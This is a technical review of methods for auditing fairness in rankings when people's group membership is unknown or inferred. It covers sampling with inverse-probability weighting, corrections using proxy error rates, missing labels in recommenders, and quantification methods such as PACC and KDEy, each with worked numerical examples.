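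Labelling only a sample was meant to reduce the work of measuring fairness. According to *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020), the metric used in the 2019 competition for search systems required every document's relevance and its authors' group. The organisers therefore limited the task to re-ranking a few documents, and later suspected that this might be too easy a test of fairness.

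### Inverse-probability weighting

The auditor gives each place i in the list a selection probability πᵢ, draws a sample of places, and obtains true labels for the people in them. Kırnap and colleagues use top-heavy sampling, in which people near the top are more likely to be selected. The estimate of women's exposure is:

estimated exposure = Σ aᵢ × vᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the labelled places

Here vᵢ is the position weight, and aᵢ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Dividing by πᵢ makes each labelled person also represent similar people the auditor did not select, so a woman with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times.

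The estimate is right on average because place i enters the sample with probability πᵢ and then adds aᵢvᵢ/πᵢ. Its average contribution is therefore πᵢ × aᵢvᵢ/πᵢ = aᵢvᵢ, the same as its contribution to the true exposure. This holds for any selection probabilities above zero, but if the auditor never samples below rank 10, no weighting can recover the exposure there.

Suppose the auditor of the six job candidates can afford two labels, and picks one of the top two candidates and one of the other four at random. The selection probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4. Both of the top two are men, so the first label adds nothing to women's exposure, and the estimate depends on the second:

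| Second person labelled | Estimated exposure of women | Share of the list's total |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 3 (woman) | 0.500 / 0.25 = 2.000 | 0.605 |
| Rank 4 (man) | 0 | 0 |
| Rank 5 (woman) | 0.387 / 0.25 = 1.547 | 0.468 |
| Rank 6 (woman) | 0.356 / 0.25 = 1.425 | 0.431 |
| Average | 1.243 | 0.376 |

The average estimate matches the true share of 0.376, but no single sample gives that value, and one in four gives an estimate of zero exposure for women. The standard deviation is 0.23. With a third label, also from the lower four places, the estimates range from 0.22 to 0.54 and the standard deviation falls to 0.13.

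An estimate from a single sample can also be impossibly high. If the auditor labels the men at ranks 1 and 4, the estimated exposure of all men in the list is 1/0.5 + 0.431/0.25 = 3.723, or 113% of the list's total exposure.

### Exact and approximate estimates

The method covers four fair-ranking metrics, including exposure, for two groups. Kırnap and colleagues describe their estimator as unbiased. This is exactly true for sums, such as a group's total exposure, but only approximately true for the many fairness metrics that also involve a ratio or a distance.

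The exposure difference, for example, depends on the number of women in the list. The auditor doesn't know that number and has to estimate it from the sample too, so each group's average is a ratio of two estimates. Such ratios are close to unbiased in large samples, but not in small ones. In the two-label example, the true difference is −0.27, but the estimate averages −0.40 when the sample includes a woman. A quarter of the time the sample includes no woman, and the average for women is undefined (0/0).

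The error in distances is more predictable, since sampling tends to inflate them. With a target of one half, women's true shortfall is 0.124, but the absolute gap between their estimated share and the target averages 0.176, because errors in either direction can raise an absolute value. Sampling also inflates rND and divergences such as the one in AWRF, so a perfectly fair list will look somewhat unfair in most samples. An auditor can avoid this by reporting the signed gap, with its standard error, instead of the absolute gap.

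The weighting formula works for any number of groups, but its use is limited by how many labels fall in each one. If a group makes up 10% of a long list and its members are spread evenly, a sample of ten has about a 35% chance of including none of them.

### Top-heavy and uniform sampling

Kırnap and colleagues tested the method on simulated rankings, book recommendations and TREC data, labelling 10% of the items in some experiments. They compared it with computing the metric on the labelled items alone, and compared top-heavy sampling with uniform sampling. They conclude that the method is a reliable alternative to labelling every item or labelling at random, even with few labels.

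If the auditor draws the same two-person samples from the six candidates but doesn't divide by πᵢ, women's share of the labelled exposure averages 0.26 instead of 0.376. The estimate is too low because the samples over-represent the top two places, both held by men.

The benefit of top-heavy sampling depends on the attention curve. The following standard errors come from a new calculation for a list of 100 people in random order, half of them women, with ten labels. The true share is about 0.5.

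| Attention curve | Uniform sampling | Sampling in proportion to position weight |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Geometric, λ = 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

Sampling in proportion to position weight gives a modest gain over uniform sampling with logarithmic weights. The gain is larger with the geometric curve, because the top ten places hold 65% of the attention and a uniform sample of ten includes only one of them on average. Dividing by the estimated total exposure improves the uniform figures to about 0.17 and 0.34, but they are still worse than those from weighted sampling. Weighted sampling also simplifies the arithmetic, because the position weights cancel and women's estimated share of exposure is the fraction of labelled people who are women.

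Even the better design has a wide margin of error with ten labels. Precision depends mainly on the number of labels and much less on the fraction of the list they cover, so a labelling rate is a poor guide to precision unless the list's length is also known. At the same 10% rate, a list of 1,000 items gives 100 labels, and the standard error with logarithmic weights drops to about 0.05.

### Sampling compared with proxy correction

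In *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) compared top-heavy sampling with their own proxy-correction method, which predicts everyone's group and then corrects the metric using the predictions' known error rates. They wrote their own version of the sampling method and tested both on the exposure metric with two data sets. One ranks about 2,900 English and German footballers by market value, with nationality as the attribute. The other ranks about 2,000 fictional employees by how long a model predicts they will stay in their role, with marital status as the attribute. Sampling performed about as well as proxy correction only at the higher labelling rates.

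This is fair evidence that a good proxy can reduce the number of labels an audit needs, but the conditions favoured the correction in two ways. First, the correction itself used many true labels. In each run, 60% of the data was used to train the proxy and another 20% to estimate its error rates, which is about 2,300 labelled people for the footballers. The audit covered the remaining 20%, about 580 players, so labelling all of them would have taken only a quarter as many labels. The comparison is therefore relevant to an auditor who already has a tested proxy, but not to one who starts without labels.

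Second, the correction depends on an assumption about how the proxy's errors relate to rank. For the employee data, Ghazimatin and colleagues made the assumption hold by feeding the predicted labels into the model that produced the ranking. In a real audit, the auditor usually cannot make the assumption hold or check whether it does. Sampling needs no such assumption, and collecting more labels reduces its error, which is not true of the error from a false assumption.

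The two approaches can also work together. An auditor can compute exposure from the inferred probabilities for everyone, then use the sample only to estimate how wrong that figure is:

estimated exposure = Σ vᵢ × probabilityᵢ (all places) + Σ vᵢ × (aᵢ − probabilityᵢ) / πᵢ (labelled places)

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Inaccurate probabilities would make it less precise but would not bias it, because the second sum estimates their total error. With the six candidates and the same two-label design, it reduces the standard deviation of the estimated share of women from 0.23 to 0.12.

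Research on classifiers supports the general idea. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) audits medical models when doctors have confirmed the diagnosis for only a few patients. A regression fitted to those patients fills in the diagnosis for the rest. In a test on depression in health records, this cut the variance of the fairness estimates by up to 64% compared with using the labelled patients alone, enough to make a confidence interval about 40% narrower. That figure does not carry over to missing group labels, because here the outcome is missing and everyone's group is known. The method also assumes that the labelled patients are a uniform random sample.

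### When the system decides which labels exist

In large recommender systems, the label most often missing is whether a user would like an item. Merit-based metrics need this label, so the gap affects them even when every creator's group is known. *Measuring Fairness in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems with Missing Labels* (2024), by Dong, Jin and colleagues, all at TikTok or its parent company ByteDance, studies one such metric. Of the videos a user would like, it measures the share that the system recommends, and compares that share across groups of creators.

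The paper shows with an example that ordinary records cannot establish whether a system is fair. A system recommends 100 videos from each of two groups, and users like all of them. Each group's rate is the share of its likable videos that the system recommended. In one version, users would have liked none of the omitted videos, so both groups have a rate of 100% and the system is fair. In the other, users would also have liked 100 of the first group's omitted videos, so that group's rate is 50% while the second group's is still 100%. The records are identical in both versions. (By the paper's own formula, the standard deviation of the rates divided by their mean, the second version scores 1/3, though the paper prints 2/3.) Counting unseen videos as disliked, a common shortcut, would make both versions look fair. Predicting users' preferences doesn't solve the problem, since nobody can check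 the predictions on videos that users never saw.

The remedy is again to sample by design. For a small random fraction of requests, such as fewer than one in 1,000, the system recommends videos chosen uniformly at random. The analysis then compares two figures for each group:

relative rate of group k = share of ordinary recommendations that are liked and from group k / share of random recommendations that are liked and from group k

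The true rate also includes the overall chance that the system recommends a video, but this is the same for every group and cancels out of the metric.

Dong and colleagues applied this to two weeks of TikTok data from Japan in April and May 2024, with 150,000 ordinary recommendations a day and 300,000 random ones in total. They compared creators aged 18 to 24 with everyone else. Their threshold was 11.1%, which is the score when one group's rate is 80% of the other's. The score was below this every day, and significantly below it on all days but April 25. In simulations, the estimates were much less precise when users liked few of the random videos, so a platform with a huge catalogue and users with narrow tastes would need more random recommendations.

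### Refusal to disclose

An auditor cannot make a randomly selected person reveal their race or age, whereas a platform can show a randomly selected video. If some people refuse, the chance of obtaining person i's label is πᵢ × rᵢ, where πᵢ is the probability that the person is selected and rᵢ is the probability that they answer if selected. Dividing by πᵢ alone then no longer gives the right average.

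If everyone is equally likely to answer, missing answers do little damage. The auditor can divide by the overall response rate and accept a wider margin of error. If the chance of answering depends only on something the auditor can see, such as rank or department, the auditor can estimate a separate response rate for each part of the list and correct in the same way.

Refusal is a serious problem when it depends on the group itself. *Fairness Risks for Group-conditionally Missing Demographics* (2024) gives the example of older people who apply for entry-level jobs and prefer not to reveal their age. It also allows for false answers. Suppose that 60% of women and 90% of men answer, and the auditor calculates women's share of the exposure among respondents. In the running example, the estimate tends towards 0.29 instead of 0.376 as the auditor draws more samples. Labelling more people reduces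 the sampling error but not this bias. The auditor cannot detect the bias from the answers alone, because the same answers could come from a list with fewer women, all of whom respond.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tests group-dependent refusal by removing labels from US census data, in some runs making labels four times scarcer outside the largest combination of race and sex. The audit's recommended way of making a classifier fairer changed in 37% of comparisons across all the runs with missing labels, and in 54% when Tomar repeated the audit with complete labels but a new random seed, which also changed the sampled data. The result concerns the choice of method. It does not show that refusals leave a measured gap intact, because Tomar hid the labels only from the methods under comparison and always measured fairness with the complete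 set.

Survey researchers often deal with refusal by drawing a random subsample of the people who did not answer and trying harder to reach them. If everyone in the subsample eventually responds, dividing by both selection probabilities restores the guarantee. A full response is realistic among people who ignored an email, but much less so among those who fear that disclosure will count against them. Companies that rely on voluntary disclosure face the same difficulty with their whole applicant pool.

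An auditor can avoid refusals by asking annotators to judge each person's group from public information, as Ghazimatin and colleagues describe for the sampling method. *Toward Automatic Group Membership Annotation for Group Fairness Evaluation* (Chen, Yang and Fang, 2024) proposes using language models instead. Either way, the labels are again guesses, and inverse-probability weighting corrects for who was selected but not for wrong labels.

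## Correcting a metric with known error rates, 2022

For rankings of two groups, Ghazimatin and colleagues also worked out when an auditor can correct a metric calculated from proxy labels. Their corrections use the error rate for each group. If the groups are men and women, p is the share of men mislabeled as women and q is the share of women mislabeled as men.

### The impossibility theorem

Ghazimatin and colleagues first prove that scores and proxy labels alone cannot show whether a ranking is perfectly fair or as unfair as possible. The proof compares two processes that give people scores and sort them by score:

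- In the fair process, a coin flip decides each person's sex, and the score is a random number between 0 and 2, whatever the sex. The proxy labels everyone who scores 1 or more as a woman.
- In the unfair process, a coin flip again decides sex, but women get a random score between 1 and 2 and men get one between 0 and 1. The proxy is always right.

The auditor sees the same data in both cases. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and the people labelled as women are exactly those with a score of 1 or more. The auditor therefore cannot tell the two processes apart by any calculation on these data. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, had proved a similar result for classifiers.

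The two processes do differ in their error rates. The proxy is wrong about half of each sex in the fair process and about nobody in the unfair one, so a test of the proxy would reveal which process is at work. But knowing the error rates is not enough in general, as the following example, which is not from the paper, shows:

| Rank | Proxy label | True sex, fair list | True sex, unfair list |
|---|---|---|---|
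| 1 | M | M | M |
| 2 | M | W | M |
| 3 | W | W | M |
| 4 | M | M | M |
| 5 | W | W | W |
| 6 | W | M | W |
| 7 | M | M | W |
| 8 | W | W | W |

Both lists have four women and four men, and the proxy mislabels one woman and one man in each, so p and q are 0.25 in both. The first list has exact pairwise parity, while in the second every man ranks above every woman. To choose between them, the auditor needs to know which positions in the list are mislabeled.

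### Two assumptions that make measurement possible

Ghazimatin and colleagues drew six diagrams of how true membership, proxy label and score might influence one another. In two, membership is unconnected to the score, so the ranking is fair by assumption. In another two, the theorem rules out any estimate. The remaining two correspond to the assumptions under which a correction works.

Under the assumption of **independent errors**, the proxy label has no relation to the score among people of the same sex, so p and q are the same at every rank. The paper's example is a proxy that infers race or gender from names in a ranking by cognitive tests. Awasthi and colleagues add the example of crowd workers who make random mistakes when they label people. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) describes the assumption as common in research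 on classifiers, though its own method does not rely on it.

In **label-driven ranking**, true sex has no relation to the score among people with the same proxy label, so the share of people labelled as women whose true sex is female is the same at every rank. This can happen if the ranking system uses the proxy label, or features derived from it, and has no other information related to sex.

Hiring can fit either assumption when race is inferred from surnames and addresses. If a manager reviews applications without names, surnames cannot directly affect the decision, which supports independent errors. If the manager sees names and addresses but not race, any discrimination must rely on the same information as the proxy, which is closer to a label-driven ranking. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) discusses closely related assumptions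 for race inferred this way.

The match is less exact in the second case because a proxy label only rounds what the manager sees. In an earlier example, position depended only on the inferred probability of being a woman, and labels made by cutting that probability at 0.5 gave 154% of the true exposure gap. The correction for label-driven rankings lowers this to 82%, an overcorrection that occurs because, among people labelled as women, the actual women tend to have more feminine names than the others and so still rank lower.

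### The correction formulas

The formulas use β, the true share of women in the population, and x, the share of people whom the proxy labels as women:

x = β(1 − q) + (1 − β)p

The paper's formulas become simpler with three more quantities:

c = 1 − p − q

d = β(1 − β)c / (x(1 − x))

u = βq / (1 − x)

Here, c is the chance that a woman gets the label "woman" minus the chance that a man gets it. u is the share of women among people labelled as men, and d is the share of women among people labelled as women minus u.

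| Metric | Independent errors | Label-driven ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise gap | measured / d | measured × c |
| Women's share of exposure | (measured − p) / c | u + d × measured |
| rND | measured / c | measured × d |

The pairwise gap is the share of woman–man pairs in which the man ranks higher minus the share in which the woman does, so a gap of 0 is fair.

The exposure formulas are the easiest to derive. If errors are independent, the expected share of people labelled as women at any rank is (1 − q) times the true share of women plus p times the true share of men. This equals p + c × the true share of women, and solving for that share gives the correction. If the ranking is label-driven, the true share is calculated from the labels instead. A fixed fraction of the people labelled as women are women, and a smaller fixed fraction, u, of those labelled as men are women. rND compares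 two shares of women, so the constants p and u cancel and only the multiplier remains.

The pairwise gap is proportional to the difference between the groups' average ranks, so the corrections for it also apply to other differences in averages, including the exposure difference of Singh and Joachims.

Two of the metrics in the paper differ slightly from earlier versions. Its rND divides by the sum of the position weights instead of the largest possible value. Its exposure metric, E, is women's share of exposure minus men's. The corrected values of E are (E − p + q)/c for independent errors and d(E + 1) + 2u − 1 for label-driven rankings. A fair ranking has an E of 0 only if the groups are equal in size. Women are 44% of the authors in one of the paper's data sets, so a proportional share would give an E of −0.12. The reported value is −0.083, so women got slightly more than a proportional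 share, even though a negative E looks like a disadvantage.

All these relationships describe the process that produces rankings, and they hold only approximately for a single list. For rND, Ghazimatin and colleagues confirmed this by experiment but could not prove it.

### One measured gap, two corrections

Suppose that women and men are equally common, p is 0.1 and q is 0.3. The proxy then labels 40% of people as women. Women make up 87.5% of this group and 25% of the people labelled as men, so c is 0.6 and d is 0.625.

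| Metric | Measured with proxy labels | Corrected, independent errors | Corrected, label-driven ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise gap | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Women's share of exposure | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| rND | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

If the errors are independent, the pairwise gap measured with the proxy is too small, because mislabelled people make the two groups look more alike. If the ranking is label-driven, the measured gap is too large, because the system treats people according to their labels and some women benefit from being labelled as men. The true gap is 0.32 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, and it is impossible to tell from the scores, labels and error rates which case applies.

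In the exposure row, comparing the measured 0.34 with women's true share of one half creates a separate problem, because it suggests a shortfall of 0.16, which is larger than either corrected figure. The proxy labels undercount women throughout the list, so an auditor who uses them for exposure has to use them for the target too, or correct both.

The two corrected pairwise gaps differ by a factor of 1/(c × d), here 2.7. The product c × d is the squared correlation between true sex and the label, so the choice of assumption matters more the worse the proxy is.

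Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much a proxy distorts the gap. Awasthi and colleagues used seven models to infer gender in census records, then estimated the gap in a classifier's true positive rates with each. The true gap was −0.115. The least accurate model, at 82.7%, gave the closest estimate, −0.120, while a model with 83.8% accuracy gave −0.205. They also found that, with independent errors, it can be best for a proxy to make all its mistakes on one group. The formulas here give the same result. With equal groups and p + q = 0.4, the measured pairwise gap is 60% of the true one if the errors are evenly divided, but 71% if they are all on women.

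### Evidence for each assumption

Testing either assumption requires each person's true group, proxy label and score. An auditor who has all three for the whole list doesn't need a proxy. Checking a random sample of labels at different ranks would help, but the auditor could also use that sample to estimate the metric directly.

The best evidence therefore comes from data where true membership is known. McCartan and colleagues used a million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. The gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. Weighting by inferred probabilities, which is unbiased only under an assumption like that of a label-driven ranking, estimated the gap at 24.1 points. Their BIRDiE method, which assumes something close to independent errors, estimated it at 48.5. BIRDiE's assumption is therefore much nearer the truth for party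 registration, which is unsurprising because no one assigns voters to parties by surname.

By contrast, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* found that errors in inferred race were not independent of car insurance premiums. The study linked North Carolina voters' stated race to premiums in their ZIP codes. The errors varied with the racial make-up and economic conditions of the ZIP code, and they remained correlated with the part of the premium that the study's controls did not explain. As a result, the estimated racial gaps could be too small or too large. This problem seems likely wherever a proxy uses addresses and the ranking depends on something that also varies by neighbourhood, such as income or credit history.

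Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, studied two estimates of a gap between groups that use probabilities instead of labels. One is the weighted estimate. The other is the slope of a regression of the outcome on the probability, which is correct if the probability is unrelated to the outcome within each true group. They prove that, even when both estimates are wrong, the true gap lies between them if the relationships that each one ignores have the same sign. They use a small labelled sample to check the signs.

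The same algebra works for binary labels and the pairwise gap. In the worked case, the true gap lies between 0.12 and 0.32 if women rank lower than men with the same label and if people labelled as women rank lower than people of the same sex labelled as men. Both conditions seem plausible where an employer discriminates partly by name and partly for other reasons.

The true gap can, however, fall outside the range between the two corrected values. In the eight-person example, the measured pairwise gap is 0.50, and the corrections give 1 for independent errors and 0.25 for a label-driven ranking. The fair list's true gap of 0 is outside this range because women in that list rank higher on average than men with the same label.

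### Tests on four data sets

Ghazimatin and colleagues first tested the correction on artificial lists of 100 to 100,000 people that satisfied one assumption or the other. As the lists grew, the corrected figures converged on the true values. They then used four real or realistic data sets, repeating each test on ten splits.

The tests of independent errors used two rankings. One sorted authors on the book site Goodreads by number of fans. The paper gives the number of authors as over 209,000 in its text but about 22,000 in its data summary. The other ranking, also used in the comparison with sampling, was of footballers, with data from the video game FIFA 20. Neural networks inferred the authors' gender from first names and the players' nationality from last names. Among people of the same gender or nationality, names plausibly have little effect on fans or market value.

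The tests of label-driven rankings used criminal records of about 61,000 defendants from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending, and the employee data from the comparison with sampling, which come from IBM. The attributes were race (African-American or other) and marital status (single or other). No natural ranking in these data met the assumption, so Ghazimatin and colleagues enforced it:

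1. They sorted the data's features by how well they predicted the protected attribute.
2. They trained the proxy on the more predictive half.
3. They trained a ranking model on the proxy label and the less predictive half.

The table gives the proxies' average accuracy and error rates, with women, German players, African-American defendants and single employees as the groups of interest. The last column, newly calculated from those averages, shows how many times larger the corrected pairwise gap is with independent errors than with a label-driven ranking.

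| Data set | Proxy model | Accuracy | p | q | Ratio of the two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads | Neural network | 90% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1.6 |
| FIFA | Neural network | 77% | 0.16 | 0.33 | 3.7 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 62% | 0.30 | 0.48 | about 20 |
| COMPAS | Random forest | 63% | 0.35 | 0.39 | about 15 |
| COMPAS | Support vector machine | 62% | 0.29 | 0.50 | about 22 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 62% | 0.29 | 0.50 | about 22 |
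| IBM | Neural network | 60% | 0.26 | 0.68 | over 100 |
| IBM | Random forest | 70% | 0.05 | 0.85 | about 35 |
| IBM | Support vector machine | 68% | 0.06 | 0.87 | about 70 |
| IBM | Logistic regression | 68% | 0.06 | 0.86 | about 55 |

On the Goodreads and FIFA data, the corrected figures were significantly closer to the truth than the uncorrected ones for all three metrics. These results are more convincing because the rankings existed independently of the proxy and the true gaps were large. However, choosing the wrong correction can make an estimate less accurate. The true pairwise gap between German and English players was 0.237. If errors are independent, the gap measured with the proxy is about 0.13, and the correction for label-driven rankings would lower this to about 0.06.

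On the COMPAS and IBM data, the corrections reduced the average error in the pairwise and exposure metrics with every proxy. Ghazimatin and colleagues conclude that the corrections work whatever the proxy's error rates. However, the average true pairwise gaps were only −0.004 for COMPAS and 0.037 for IBM. The correction multiplies the measured gap by c, which was between 0.06 and 0.26, so it moves any measurement close to zero. Reporting a gap of zero every time might have reduced the error about as much. The IBM proxies also contained little information about marital status. Since 31% of the employees were single, labelling everyone "other" would have been correct for 69% of them.

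The correction did poorly for rND on the IBM data. Ghazimatin and colleagues suggest that the data set was too small to give reliable error rates for the top 10% of the ranking, about 40 people in each test, which was the only part their rND covered. Chance is another likely cause. Because rND adds up absolute differences, it is well above zero even for a random order. By a rough calculation, 400 people in random order, 31% of them single, would have an average rND of about 0.14, close to the 0.124 in the paper. Most of this is noise unrelated to the proxy's errors, and multiplying the measured value by a small d shrinks that noise in the estimate but not in the true value.

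The corrected figures were also inaccurate when the random forest was the proxy on COMPAS. Ghazimatin and colleagues think the assumption may have failed despite their efforts to enforce it. They tested it in every run at the 10% significance level, and it passed in 87% of runs with the random forest, compared with 93% to 96% for the other COMPAS proxies. But the test was lenient. It compared scores separately among people with each proxy label and counted a failure only if both comparisons were significant, although a real difference in either would break the assumption. Chance alone would make both significant in about 1% of runs, but at least 4% failed with every proxy, so the assumption may have been slightly wrong for all four.

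However, Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025) later tested both rND corrections on searches of Wikipedia in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* and found them no better than uncorrected labels.

### When p + q approaches 1

If p + q equals 1, women and men are equally likely to get the label "woman", so the labels contain no information about sex. The corrections for independent errors then divide by zero. In an experiment with p fixed at 0.3, the corrected figures varied more as q approached 0.7. At exactly 0.7, Ghazimatin and colleagues used the uncorrected figure. Above 0.7 the corrections worked again, because labels that are wrong more often than chance still contain information.

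Small mistakes in the estimated error rates matter most near this limit. If p + q is 0.90, the correction multiplies rND by 10. An auditor who underestimates the sum by 0.03 would multiply rND by about 8, and one who overestimates it by 0.03 would multiply rND by about 14.

The corrections for label-driven rankings stay stable as the proxy gets worse, but the corrected gap shrinks to zero. These corrections assume that the ranking depends on sex only through the label, so if the label carries no information about sex, the ranking cannot favour either sex. A company could therefore make almost any ranking look fair by choosing a poor proxy and claiming that the ranking is label-driven. An auditor should accept that claim only with evidence of what information the ranking system uses.

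### More than two groups

The formulas cover one attribute with two values. Ghazimatin and colleagues suggest handling more groups by comparing each group in turn with everyone else, and leave a full extension to future work.

The comparison also has a weakness when errors are independent of the score. Suppose a proxy mislabels Black people as White more often than it mislabels Asian people as White. The share of non-White people it labels as White then depends on how many of them are Black, which can change from the top of the list to the bottom. The error rate p for the White group would therefore vary with rank, even though the errors within each of the three groups are unrelated to the score. A correction for several groups has to account for how often the proxy mistakes each group for each of the others.

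## Estimating group shares and reporting ranges, 2019 to 2026

Prefix metrics such as rKL require each group's share of the top 10 or top 100 places, but not each person's group. Quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates such shares. Many quantification methods can handle several groups, which the 2022 corrections could not.

Fabris (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, used quantification to audit classifiers and found that it measured demographic parity more accurately than earlier methods in five sets of experiments. The study also presents quantification as a way to measure fairness without letting anyone infer an individual's group. The methods described here only partly achieve this, because they start from a classifier's prediction of each person's group.

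### Why counting labels gives the wrong share

Labeling everyone with a classifier and counting the labels is the obvious way to estimate a group's share, but it can give the wrong answer. In the journal version of their study of search results, Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a classifier assigns 40 of 100 candidates to a minority group that has only 30 members. A fairness metric would then overstate the group's visibility.

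A classifier that mislabels a quarter of each group would produce this result. On average, it would correctly identify 22.5 of the 30 members and wrongly count 17.5 of the other 70 people as members. It would estimate the share at 30% if the true share were 10%, and at 50% if it were 50%. It therefore halves every difference between two shares, including the difference between the top of a list and the target.

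The adjusted count, which George Forman proposed in 2005, reverses the error:

true share = (share labelled − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The false positive rate is p, and the true positive rate is 1 − q. In the example, the formula gives (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.30. Ghazimatin and colleagues use the same calculation for exposure, and an auditor who applies it to several prefixes needs errors to be independent of rank, as they do.

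The classifier's error rates for each group must also be the same in the labelled data and the list, although the group shares may differ. Quantification researchers call this situation prior probability shift.

The formula can give impossible estimates for short lists. If the classifier labels only two people in a top ten as minority members, the estimated minority share is (0.20 − 0.25) / 0.50, or −10%.

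### The adjusted count for several groups

The next table gives invented error rates for a classifier with three groups, and the labels it assigns in one list.

| Label | White people | Black people | Asian people | Share of the list with this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 30% | 20% | 58% |
| Black | 5% | 65% | 10% | 24% |
| Asian | 5% | 5% | 70% | 18% |

Each row gives an equation. The first is 0.90 × White share + 0.30 × Black share + 0.20 × Asian share = 0.58. Solving the three together gives true shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, so counting labels overstates the White share by eight points and understates the Black share by six. In matrix form:

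t = M × s

Here t is the list of label shares, M is the table of error rates, and s is the list of true shares the auditor wants to estimate.

An auditor could instead correct each group's estimated share separately, treating everyone else as one group, as Ghazimatin and colleagues suggested. In *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification*, Moreo, González and del Coz (2024) report that this approach has done worse in tests than methods designed for several groups, because the make-up of the combined group varies.

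### PACC and KDEy

Probabilistic adjusted classify and count (PACC) uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its predicted labels. Each column of M holds the average probabilities for labelled members of one group, and t holds the averages for the list. Jaenich and colleagues use a version that finds the valid set of shares closest to solving the equations, so it never returns a negative share.

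Among the six job candidates, the inferred probability of being a woman averages 0.767 for the three women and 0.233 for the three men. The estimated share of women in any prefix is therefore (average probability − 0.233) / 0.533.

| Prefix | Average probability | PACC estimate | True share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Top 3 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Top 4 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
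| Top 5 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| All 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The correction removes most of the error in the top four places. This is a favourable case, because the two averages come from the candidates themselves. A real auditor would have to calculate the averages from other people whose labels are known.

PACC uses only average probabilities, which can discard useful information. Suppose a classifier gives every member of one group a probability of 0.5, but gives half of another group 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, so PACC cannot distinguish them.

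KDEy, the method that Moreo and colleagues proposed, uses the whole pattern of probabilities:

1. A classifier gives each labelled person a probability for every group.
2. For each group, the method places a small bell-shaped curve on each member's set of probabilities and adds the curves together. This is kernel density estimation, the KDE in the name.
3. The classifier then gives probabilities to the people in the unlabelled list.
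4. The method looks for the mixture of group patterns that best fits the list. The weights of the mixture are the estimated group shares.

Earlier methods of this kind used a separate histogram for each group's probability, which lost the relationships between the probabilities, such as whether people with a fairly high probability of being Asian tend to have White or Black as their next most likely group. KDEy keeps these relationships, but it requires a stronger assumption than the adjusted count does, namely that the whole pattern of probabilities within each group is the same in the labelled data and in the list.

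### Learning the correction from the same query

Search results are likely to violate this assumption because most of them are relevant to the query, while most of the labelled data is not. A classifier that infers gender from text may make different mistakes on pages about football than on pages in general, in which case error rates from general data would be wrong for a football query. Jaenich and colleagues treat this as a form of sample selection bias and knew of no quantification method that could handle it.

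Their solution is to train the classifier once but learn a new correction for every query:

1. The auditor divides the labelled data into a training set and a "correction pool".
2. The search engine runs the query on the unlabelled collection, which gives the list to audit.
3. The same engine runs the same query on the correction pool, which gives a list of labelled items selected in a similar way.
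4. PACC or KDEy learns its correction from the labelled list.
5. The method estimates the group shares in several prefixes of the unlabelled list, and the auditor calculates a fairness metric from them.

The fourth step is fast enough to repeat for each query. On a desktop computer, KDEy took about 1.6 milliseconds to learn a correction and 6.4 to make each estimate.

The approach is also less tied to one metric than the 2022 corrections, since any metric based on group shares can use the estimates. Exposure is one such metric, because an auditor can calculate each group's exposure from its share of every prefix.

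### The test on Wikipedia

Jaenich and colleagues tested the method on 6.5 million English Wikipedia articles and 97 queries from the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track. They put half of the articles in the search collection and drew the labelled data from the other half. The attributes were geographic location, gender and the age of the topic. They trained a logistic regression classifier on 500 articles per group, and the main tests used a correction pool of 10,000 articles.

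The two halves came from the same collection, so their group shares were nearly identical. To make the test harder, the researchers kept at most 200 labelled results per group for each query.

The table gives the average error in the estimated metric. The first three columns cover rKL with several groups, and the last three cover rND with one group compared with all the others. Copying the pool's shares means using the group shares in the top labelled results without looking at the list itself.

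| Method | Location | Gender | Age of topic | Africa | Female | Pre-1900s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the pool's shares | 0.188 | 0.305 | 0.213 | 0.014 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| Counting labels | 0.212 | 0.068 | 0.173 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| PACC | 0.298 | 0.064 | 0.285 | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| KDEy | 0.132 | 0.037 | 0.129 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| 2022 corrections | – | – | – | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.028 |

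With several groups, KDEy reduced the error by 25% to 46% compared with counting, a statistically significant improvement for all three attributes. The remaining errors are large. An rKL of 0.13 is roughly the score of a list in which a group with a target of 50% has only 25% of every prefix. KDEy's average errors for location and topic age are about that size, so its estimate for a single query could miss serious unfairness or report unfairness where there is none. For gender, the average error corresponds to a share of about 36% instead of 50%.

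With two groups, all the errors were small. The version of rND in this test is a weighted average of the gaps between shares, so its errors can be read in percentage points. KDEy was off by 1.1 to 1.7 points and counting by 1.3 to 2.5, but the difference between them was not significant. Jaenich and colleagues suggest that the classifier was accurate enough in this case to leave little to correct.

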